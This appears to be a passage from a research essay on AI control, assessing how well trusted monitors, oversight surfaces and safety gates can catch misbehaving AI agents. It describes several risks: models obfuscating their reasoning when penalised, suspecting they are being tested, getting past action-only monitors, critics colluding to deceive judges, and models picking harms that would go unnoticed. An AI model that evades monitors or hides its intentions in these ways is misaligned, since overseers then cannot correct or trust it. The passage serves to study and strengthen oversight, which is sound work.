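Developers can choose a monitor close to the monitored model in ability, but the gap will grow if they upgrade only the monitored model. METR tracks AI progress with time horizons, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

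Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's chart of these horizons in November. The original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Suppose the original rate continues. If a monitor starts level with the strongest model and stays the same, then after $t$ months the strongest model's horizon will be

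$$2^{\,t/4}$$

times the monitor's. That is about 3 times after six months, 8 times after a year and 64 times after two years. Trusted monitors usually start out weaker, so the real ratio would be larger.

Capabilities may be advancing faster still inside a developer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could support more than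 one interpretation.

None of these numbers can be converted directly into Engels and colleagues' ratings, and a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The leading models' horizons are now many hours long, so recent doublings probably represent more progress than the early ones did.

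In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, Naam calculates, extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. A constant exaggeration would matter little here, because it would not change the ratio between the monitor's horizon and the monitored model's. But Naam also argues that horizons at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If so, a fixed monitor would still fall behind, but more slowly.

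### Does checking stay easier than doing?

Trusted monitoring relies heavily on the assumption that judging work takes less ability than producing it. How much the capability gap matters depends on whether this is true. People who think it will remain true can point to several results. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from a different family detected another model's errors as well as a much stronger one did. In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, extra ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. Theoretical work also describes forms of debate in which an honest debater can win with modest computing power, however much a dishonest one has.

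Some failures that look like a lack of ability are caused by missing instructions. In Xu's tests on data leaks, stronger monitors did no better than weaker ones, though the sample of nine was small. The same models scored at least 99.7% when Xu told them exactly what to compare, so they were already able to make the comparison.

Others doubt that the advantage extends to the work that matters most. In *Cross-Model Disagreement*, stronger checkers detected more errors on open-ended factual questions, presumably because recognising a wrong fact requires knowing something about the right one. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Saunders and others that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. In the code review game, programmers gained more from extra ability than reviewers did. A debater can also win with a persuasive argument that is too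 convoluted for the judge to evaluate, a problem theorists are still working on.

Models also seem to be improving more slowly at judgement than at carrying out tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, but this is much harder where success is ill-defined, as it often is when deciding whether an action is harmful. Even if a developer upgrades its monitor as often as its working model, the monitor may therefore improve less at its job.

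The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different checks in mind. A flaw that is very hard to find can be very easy to confirm once someone points it out. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a useful critic could give the judge an input on which the proposed program failed, and the judge only had to work through that case. Confirming that no such input exists is much harder. A strong critic can therefore make a weak judge much better at rejecting bad work, even if the judge has no reason to trust the critic, because checking will expose a false objection. But if the critic reports no flaws, the judge learns little unless the critic is both capable and honest. Engels and colleagues warn that two advanced models that are supposed to be opponents might cooperate to deceive a judge, and a critic could do that by not reporting the flaws it finds.

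An overseer can also be less capable than the agent if it does not have to judge the agent's work. In a simulation in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent had to cross a grid that contained lava. The overseer did not know the agent's destination and could only pick random moves that avoided the lava. The two still learned to work together so that the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. Like a baseline controller in the Simplex architecture, the overseer had to recognise danger but did not have to understand the mission. Unlike a baseline controller, it could act only when the agent asked for help, so safety depended on the agent's cooperation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this limit, as they set out to study accidents and overreliance rather than agents that work against their overseers.

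### A weak monitor is easier to trust

As the capability gap grows, a developer must choose between keeping its old monitor and replacing it with a stronger one. The developer can trust the old monitor partly because it is weak, but that weakness also makes it worse at its task with each new generation of monitored models. The developer would have to test a stronger monitor to show that it is not inclined to deceive.

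The developer's evidence about the monitored model also comes from this kind of testing, and the developer evidently considers that evidence insufficient, or it would not need a monitor. The closer the two models are in ability, the harder it is to explain why the tests should be enough to trust one but not the other.

The monitor needs slightly less trust than the model it watches. It usually only returns a score, so a disloyal monitor does little damage unless the monitored model is also disloyal. A developer could accept weaker evidence that the monitor is loyal if the two models were unlikely to both be disloyal. That is hardest to argue when the same company trained both in similar ways, because whatever went wrong in one may have gone wrong in the other.

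## Can the monitor see what it needs to see?

A stronger monitor helps only if it receives good enough evidence. Suppose an AI agent emails a customer list to an outside address. The email is routine if the sales manager asked for it in a meeting that morning, and a leak if nobody did. A monitor that reads only the email cannot distinguish the two cases, however capable it is.

Engineers of self-adaptive systems settle this when they build the probes. If they decide that the loop needs a reading of the drone's battery charge, they install a gauge and test it against a known charge. Nobody knows how to build a gauge for whether a language model is sabotaging its task, so developers have to rely on whatever the model exposes as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether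 it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent. A developer can build a better monitor, but some agents' reasoning is harder to understand than others'.

### The four oversight surfaces

An oversight surface is anything about a model that a monitor can observe. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report that UK AISI published in May, examines how well today's surfaces are likely to keep working. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four surfaces.

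| Oversight surface | What a monitor can read | Why it is useful now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | The numbers a model computes as it works | Simple classifiers can detect some properties, and developers have begun to use them in products | Internal concepts that match no human ones |
| Chain of thought | The text in which a model works through a task | People can read it, and it is the most informative signal available | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
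| External actions | Commands, use of tools and other effects on the outside world | Some harmful actions are plainly incriminating | Work and surroundings too complex for a reviewer to judge |
| Communication between agents | The messages that AI systems exchange | The messages are in ordinary text | Messages or stored memories in numerical formats |

None of these surfaces was designed as a probe. Models write out their reasoning because it helps them get the right answer, and a developer who found a better way to get right answers might remove the text without intending to affect oversight. Taylor and colleagues therefore call the properties behind current oversight "contingent". They identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Any one of them may not happen, but they judge that some loss is likely unless developers act, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to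 make up for it. UK AISI adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many relevant properties are not routinely tracked. The report is not about vastly superhuman systems, and its ratings cover the period before AI research is fully automated.

The experts disagreed about how useful each surface will be, and some of this disagreement concerns future models. In a latent reasoning architecture, the model reasons entirely in its internal state. If such architectures replace today's text-based reasoning, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear. Reading activations might compensate, but the experts also disagreed about how many non-human concepts models will have and how much these will matter.

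They were also divided on whether it is enough to watch a model's actions and block, undo or repeat the suspicious ones. If it is, a developer can rely mostly on safeguards that operate while the model is in use; otherwise, the developer needs stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned.

The remaining disagreements concern that evidence. The experts disagreed about whether the results of honeypots, controlled scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, mean much. More recent evidence favours the doubters, since models often seem to suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Developers can also train models to be honest or to make their reasoning more transparent, but the experts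 disagreed about whether the effects would last outside the training environment.

### A limit on every monitor

Whether a monitor can rely on actions alone depends on how different harmful and harmless work look in the record. Wan and colleagues' first theorem gives the conditions for a guarantee that holds for any generator, and their second describes what a gate can achieve with incomplete observations.

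Take an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, such as sending the customer list with or without permission. Let $\bar\alpha$ be an upper limit on the gate's risk of admitting a bad action in the unsafe situation, $\beta$ an upper limit on its probability of refusing the good action in the safe one, and $\delta$ the distinguishability of the two situations. Then

$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ \ge\ 1 .$$

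Distinguishability, $\delta$, is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any feature of the record. If a warning sign appears in 40% of the unsafe cases and 10% of the safe ones, and nothing else in the record separates them, $\delta$ is 0.3. At $\delta=0$ the two situations produce each possible record with the same probability, and at $\delta=1$ a perfect observer could always tell them apart.

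A gate can respond only to the record, so its probability of admitting the action can differ between the two situations by at most $\delta$. If it admits the action in the safe situation with probability at least $1-\beta$, it must admit it in the unsafe one with probability at least $1-\beta-\delta$. For example, if $\delta$ is 0.3 and good actions must pass 90% of the time, bad ones pass at least $0.9-0.3=60\%$ of the time. A gate that refuses whenever the warning sign appears achieves this minimum exactly.

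| Distinguishability | Bad actions that pass if the gate refuses 10% of good ones | Bad actions that pass if it refuses 1% of good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 90% | at least 99% |
| 0.3 | at least 60% | at least 69% |
| 0.6 | at least 30% | at least 39% |
| 0.9 | no lower limit | at least 9% |
| 0.98 | no lower limit | at least 1% |

The right-hand column is closer to what developers need, because reviewers can handle only a few false alarms. Keeping both error rates at 1% requires a distinguishability of at least 0.98.

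The proof doesn't depend on how the gate reaches its decision, so the limit applies equally to a fixed rule, a language model and a human expert. A more capable monitor may get closer to the limit by making better use of the record, but it can't get past the limit, so upgrading the monitor doesn't make up for missing evidence.

Collecting more readings can help, though slowly. For readings with normally distributed noise and a linear relationship to the state, Wan and colleagues show that $T$ readings give a distinguishability of at most

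$$\delta\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{T}}{2}\,s ,$$

where $s$ is the largest difference that the two situations can make to one reading, measured in units of the noise. If $s$ is 0.1, a distinguishability of 0.3 takes at least 36 readings, and 0.9 takes at least 324. If $s$ is zero, no number of readings helps. A monitor could read the email to the outside address a thousand times without learning what the sales manager said in the meeting.

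Wan and colleagues point out that a system with incomplete observations can still be safe, and list three ways to handle the ambiguity. Engineers can rule out the unsafe situation at design time, for instance by preventing the agent from sending email outside the company. The gate can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as sending the list with the personal details removed. Or it can refuse the action and hand over to the fallback. The theorem rules out reliably deciding from the record which situation is real.

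A gate that keeps to these options will refuse more often when its evidence is poor, but it won't admit more bad actions. The developer fixes a trusted monitor's false alarm rate in advance, so poor evidence makes the monitor miss more bad actions instead, and reviewers can't tell this from their workload.

The theorem also treats the two records as given, but a monitored model produces much of its own record. If the model can make harmful work look more like harmless work, it lowers $\delta$ and raises the minimum miss rate for any monitor. The chain of thought is especially vulnerable because the model writes all of it. Wan and colleagues' rule is that information from a generator is harmless if it can only shrink the set of permitted actions. This suggests that a monitor can refuse an action because the model's reasoning looks suspicious, but should not allow one because the reasoning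 sounds innocent. A monitor that gives an entire transcript a single score does not separate these two uses of the reasoning.

### Two components, one set of facts

Two components can have different designs and different makers, share none of the errors of judgement that make models fail together, and still be wrong at the same time because someone gave both the same false information. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action once in 100 requests, and its gate wrongly approves one unsafe action in 100. If these failures are independent, an unsafe action goes through once in 10,000 requests. Now suppose that the evidence behind both decisions is false in one request out of 200, and that both components fail whenever it is. If $c$ is the probability of false evidence, then

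$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=c+(1-c)\,p_A\,p_B\approx 0.51\% ,$$

which is about 51 times the earlier figure. Making the agent and the gate perfect would reduce it only to 0.5%.

The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 could have misled a monitor in this way, because Claude's instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation. A monitor that relied on the same instructions would have interpreted an attack on a real system as part of the exercise. A log of network traffic would have provided evidence that did not depend on the instructions.

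*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured the effect of shared evidence in a simulated power grid. The grid's operator limits how much power its 26 solar installations may export, because too much would raise the voltage on nearby lines. An AI agent or other program asks to relax the limits for a few installations, and a gate approves or rejects the request. A request is safe if every voltage would stay within 5% of its nominal value after the limits are relaxed.

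The ordinary gate estimates the state of the grid from sensors, data sent by the solar installations, forecasts of demand and records of how the network is connected. It screens these for implausible values, then simulates the request. The agent uses the same data and simulation. Xia ran a separate "true" grid, hidden from both the gate and the agent, to determine which of 1,654 requests were really safe.

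With accurate data, the ordinary gate worked well, wrongly approving 3% of unsafe requests and refusing 3% of safe ones. With corrupted shared data, it approved 95% of unsafe requests. Xia's alternative gate keeps the ordinary check and adds two others:

1. It reads the voltage at four smart meters, which report through a separate channel. It chooses the meters where the request should raise the voltage most, adds the predicted rise to each reading and checks that the total is within the limit.
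2. It carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction.

If the request fails any check, the gate refuses it and refers it to a human operator. With the same corruption, this gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests but refused 22% of safe ones.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with corrupted data | Safe requests refused with accurate data |
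|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary, plus repeated readings from the solar installations | 94% | 3% |
| Ordinary, plus a comparison of meter readings with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Xia's gate | 3.1% | 22% |

Making the gate stricter improved safety a little but caused many more false refusals, and repeating the readings from the same source barely helped. Independent readings also had to be able to overrule the shared data. When Xia instead fed the four meter readings into the estimate of the grid's state, the other data largely outweighed them. With false refusals held equal, this approach approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for a gate that checked each reading directly against the limit.

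The second theorem gives a rough idea of what the meters contributed. The ordinary gate approved 97% of safe requests and 95% of unsafe ones, a difference of two percentage points, so it barely distinguished them. Xia's gate approved 78% of safe requests and 3.1% of unsafe ones, so its evidence must have had a distinguishability of at least 0.75.

The test behind the 22% was demanding because every safe request was within 1% of the voltage limit. Without the trial step, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests it approved from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests it refused from 11% to 37%.

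The 3.1% figure comes from only 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.3% to 7.3%. It also applies only to corruption aimed at the ordinary gate. When the corruption targeted the new gate, 20% of unsafe requests got through. Xia got that result only after changing the design so that the predicted rise, like the voltage readings, relied on data the operator controlled. Xia tested only one network, without changes over time, and against a limited range of attacks.

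The meter evidence can still share errors with the simulation, because the gate looks up how each meter is connected in the same records that the simulation uses. When those records contained a particular kind of wiring error, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and Xia's gate approved 12%.

Xia also used three Claude models as the agent, with access to the meters. Without a gate, they read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs, and with corrupted data none of them approved an unsafe request in full. But the check was voluntary, and a misleading note in the data led two of the three models to approve unsafe requests, which Xia's gate blocked. In a further experiment, two of the models could call the gate as a tool, and they did so in at least 93% of runs. Making the gate's approval compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations were requests the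 gate itself had wrongly approved. Making a check compulsory is useful when an agent might skip it, but it does not improve the evidence the check relies on.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

For many kinds of misbehaviour, it would be most useful for a monitor to see what the model is trying to do, and the chain of thought comes closest to showing this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), co-written by researchers at several leading developers, explains why the text should be informative even though the model writes it. Hard problems take more steps than a model can carry out internally, so it has to write down intermediate results, much as people do for long multiplication, and a monitor can read them. This applies only to problems the model can't solve silently, and there will be fewer of those as silent reasoning improves.

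In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

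AISI measures, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网 reports that earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. These figures do not translate directly to planning a harmful action, but a model might be able to form a plan of similar difficulty without writing anything for a monitor to read.

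AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions. In simulated tests, recent models were more often able than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions, although it caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

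OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, investigates the causes using two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Silent reasoning improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity (better prediction of text). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can control its text may have no reason to. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as model intelligence increases.

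How much developers can do about this depends on which cause matters most. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) offers two explanations for the recent decline. More capable models may make fewer mistakes, and so need less text to recover from them. The decline may also come from looped architectures, which pass each word through the same layers several times and so allow more computation that isn't written out. Some people have speculated that Astra has a looped architecture. A developer could avoid looped architectures, with some drawbacks, but could hardly stop making its models more capable.

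draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with better silent reasoning, and that changes in architecture can add to the effect. If so, avoiding looped models would only slow the decline. draganover wants all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

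OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that when the model misbehaves, its reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this finding and argues that OpenAI, though investing in other methods, has no promising replacement for reading the reasoning. The essay predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do what OpenAI now relies on it for.

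### Training on a monitor's verdicts

A MAPE-K loop can safely act on what it measures. When packet loss on a link in the Leuven network gets too high, the loop raises the transmission power and counts the packets again. This does not cause the link to underreport its losses. A written chain of thought is less dependable. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once OpenAI told them they were being monitored.

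Training makes the problem worse. Let $b$ be the share of tasks in which a model misbehaves and $v$ the probability that the misbehaviour is visible to the monitor. Leaving false alarms aside, the monitor then flags a share

$$f=b\times v$$

of all tasks. Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and 90% of this is visible, so the monitor flags 9%. The developer trains the model with a penalty for each flag, and the rate falls to 3%. The model may now misbehave in only 3.3% of tasks, with visibility unchanged. Or it may misbehave as often as before, with visibility down to 30%. The penalty depends only on $f$, so training rewards both changes equally, and the monitor's own figures cannot show which one took place. In the second case, the developer has the same amount of misbehaviour as before and a much worse monitor.

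An experiment at OpenAI showed that training can reduce visibility in this way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to keep its intentions out of the text but still cheated at a significant rate, so anyone who counted only the monitor's flags would have thought the penalty had worked. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

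Grading models' reasoning may not always damage monitorability. OpenAI has also done this by accident, and it published evidence that monitorability had not declined. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. But one accident is too little evidence to show how much grading a model can undergo before its reasoning becomes less informative.

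The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers prefer, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". It also recommends standard tests of monitorability, with published results, which would help developers notice if monitorability declines. Some of the pressure remains even when the reasoning is left out of the grading, because a developer that investigates each flag and then corrects the cause through training is still acting indirectly on the monitor's flags. After many rounds, the remaining misbehaviour will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

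Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes explicitly training models to write readable reasoning from which a reader can predict their behavior. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, including some trained under direct pressure to satisfy a monitor. It also improved predictions about models without this problem on three benchmarks. The paper warns that such training should not make a model better at choosing when to be readable. To check this, researchers need evidence of what the model did that doesn't come from its reasoning. They can arrange that in an experiment, but in practice developers use the reasoning largely because they lack such evidence.

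## Which repairs restore part of the guarantee?

The guarantee for a Simplex decision module holds only if the check is exact and never passes an unsafe action, every action goes through the check, and a fallback is ready when the check rejects an action. No known method meets all of these conditions for a learned monitor. Developers can recover some of them by narrowing the learned component's task or by collecting better evidence of how well it performs its current one.

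### Letting a monitor object but not approve

The simplest repair keeps the same monitor but changes what its verdict can do. Under Zabolotnii's runtime assurance contract, every mandatory gate has to pass, and a good score from a learned component cannot substitute for any of them. The contract also forbids a learned component from changing the limits of its own authority.

Zabolotnii tested this rule on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write to a file. Half were harmless. Of the 87 harmful cases, 63 called for a block and 24 for human review. Detectors checked for writes outside the permitted area, for passwords and other secrets, and for weakened tests. Zabolotnii compared the gates with a weighted score built from the same detectors, and with a simple permission check that used only the declared file path and the format of the change.

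| Decision rule | Admitted, of 63 cases to block | Admitted, of 24 cases to review | Refused, of 87 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate must pass | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted score, a vendor's example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Weighted score, best settings in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permission check only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

In the example settings, the three detectors have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and an action is refused when the weighted total reaches 0.6. A change that sets off only one detector therefore scores at most 0.45 and goes through. A change that sets off only the two lower-weighted detectors also goes through, because it scores at most $0.30+0.25=0.55$. The seven cases that this score blocked each set off two detectors, for a total of 0.70.

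Adding up scores is not a mistake in itself, as the third row shows. Suppose each detector returns 0 or 1, every weight $w_i$ is positive, and for each detector there is some case that sets off that detector alone. Zabolotnii proves that the score and the gates then agree on every case if and only if the refusal threshold $\tau$ satisfies

$$0<\tau\le \min_i w_i .$$

If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one detector is enough to refuse the action, as with the gates. If it is higher than some weight, a case that sets off only that detector passes the score but fails the gates. With the example weights, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower to match the gates. Of the 114 combinations of weights and thresholds that Zabolotnii tried, 30 matched. The advantage of using the gates is not having to find one of those 30. The proof does not cover graded scores, which are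 what a trusted monitor normally produces.

The zeros in the table make the gates look more reliable than they are. Zabolotnii wrote both the cases and the gates, and on the first run the gates admitted seven of the 24 review cases. The zeros come from a second run, after Zabolotnii had improved the detectors in response to the first. For a fairer test, a model from another company wrote 124 new cases after seeing only the policy and a public description of the gates. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 harmful cases, and the best weighted score admitted the same 35.

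Some of those cases were debatable, such as placeholder passwords that the detector is designed to ignore. Excluding the debatable cases, the gates admitted 16 of 62 violations, or 26%, with a plausible range of 17% to 38%. No detector responded to any of the 16, so no rule for combining detectors could have caught them.

The contract therefore restores safe failure only for harms that some gate covers. A trusted monitor's flag could serve as one more gate, but its pass would not count as evidence of safety, so the safety argument would depend on the other gates. For any kind of harm they don't cover, safety would again depend on the monitor's miss rate. The contract also leads to more refusals and more waiting, which Zabolotnii has not measured in real use. Its particular form may matter little, since on 72 attempts to merge code it made the same decisions as a separately written program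 that followed the same policy.

### Checking a model's plan before using it

A gate is most useful when its check is exact. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) gets an exact check by having a language model write a complete control policy, which the model checker PRISM tests before the policy controls anything.

In their main example, a robot must visit three goals on a grid in the right order while an obstacle patrols part of the map. A move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The language model writes an ordered list of rules. One rule, for instance, allows any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal without a risk of slipping into the obstacle's path. A list may leave several moves open, so PRISM calculates the worst result that any choice among them could produce. The managing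 system uses the list only if this worst case meets every requirement:

- Reaching: the robot reaches each goal with a probability of at least 80%.
- Ordering: it stays out of each later goal until it has reached the earlier ones, also with a probability of at least 80%.
- Avoiding: on the way to each goal, it avoids the obstacle with a probability of at least 70%.

Engineers can specify any property of labelled states that they can express with "eventually", "always" or "not until" and a limit on the probability. If no stored list passes on a new map, the language model writes another. If that one also fails, the managing system postpones the run or, where possible, has PRISM compute a policy for that map alone.

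This design works even when the language model's first attempts are poor. On average, its first list passed on at most half of the maps it was written for. The model then revised its work using PRISM's reports of where each list failed, and a program made small automatic repairs. For the randomly generated maps, the model could make up to 56 attempts at one list. With that many attempts, a bad list could get past a check that sometimes errs, but this check is sound, so the retries only improved the plans. The finished lists passed on about 90% of new maps, including many larger than any the model had seen, compared with 77% for the best alternative. On the remaining maps, the failure causes delays but does not compromise safety.

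Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, and producing a new one took more than 13 minutes. The method is also limited in scale. In a version of Pac-Man, no list passed for games longer than 20 steps, partly because the requirement was close to the best any policy could achieve.

"Verified" means only that the plan meets the probability thresholds someone chose. Each avoidance requirement permits a 30% chance of collision, so with three of them, a whole run is guaranteed only to have at least a $1-3\times 0.3=10\%$ chance of avoiding all collisions. Arya and colleagues also assume that the model of the environment is exact, and they wrote by hand the vocabulary that the language model uses to express its rules.

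For AI agents, this approach suits narrow work with well-defined states, such as allocating servers or granting permissions in a fixed order. It does not work for detecting sabotage in a research project, because nobody can list the project's possible states and label the ones that count as sabotage.

### Adjusting caution to results

If no exact check exists, a developer can aim to keep the rate of harm below a chosen target. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to do this with several weak overseers. A strong agent suggests possible actions and gives each a usefulness score $U(a)$. Each overseer $i$ also scores every action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default $a_0$, such as doing nothing:

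$$\Delta(a)=\sum_i |q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)| .$$

The system picks the action with the highest value of $U(a)-\lambda\,\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ is its current level of caution. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, and adjusts:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5% and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore offsets 19 harmless ones, which is a harm rate of 5%.

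The guarantee follows from adding up these adjustments. After $T$ actions,

$$\text{average loss}=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

Above some level $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always picks the default. The default is harmless, so $\lambda$ then falls. It can therefore never rise above $\bar\lambda+\eta$, and

$$\text{average loss}\le\alpha+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

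If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and $\lambda$ starts at zero, the extra term is $11/T$, which is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and about one after 1,000. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the system faces.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort, and about half the time it had instructions to hide a flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. The least thorough solution was the default.

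| Target rate of harm | Flawed solutions used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but with a target of 5%, it kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points by which the unsupervised agent beat the default. In a text-based adventure game, however, a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's average reward.

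The proof needs a default that is harmless and overseers who score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. If a flawed solution got the same scores as the default, its penalty would be zero and no amount of caution would stop it. The system must also find out after each action whether harm occurred. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers knew which solutions contained a flaw.

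A developer using AI control often lacks this information. If people notice only half of the harmful actions, the method will hold the noticed rate at 5%, but the true rate can settle at about 10%. Overman and Bayati show that random errors and short delays in the feedback do little damage, but unnoticed harms are not random errors, because they all make the system look safer than it is. A model that could tell which harms would go unnoticed could choose those, and $\lambda$ would fall.

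Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first harm is irreversible.

### Relying on a model according to its record

A system can adjust more than its caution. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews six ways a system can change its reliance on a language model as evidence about the model accumulates. Each requires a fallback other than the model.

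| What changes | The decision | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Whether the model or another source does the job | Another source |
| Influence | How much weight the model's contribution gets | Other information to combine it with |
| Invocation | When to ask the model | A way to continue without asking |
| Oversight | Whether to check the contribution first | A way to check it |
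| Persistence | Whether to keep using an earlier contribution | A way to continue without it |
| Latitude | Which options the model may choose from | A way to enforce the limits independently of the model |

Their running example shows why a system should measure the checker as well as the model. In a 2023 study, GPT-4, now a very old model, planned how to rearrange a set of blocks, and 40 of its 100 first plans were valid. When GPT-4 judged a later set of 100 plans, it rejected seven of the 45 invalid ones and one of the 55 valid ones. A logic program containing the task's rules would have rejected all 45 invalid plans.

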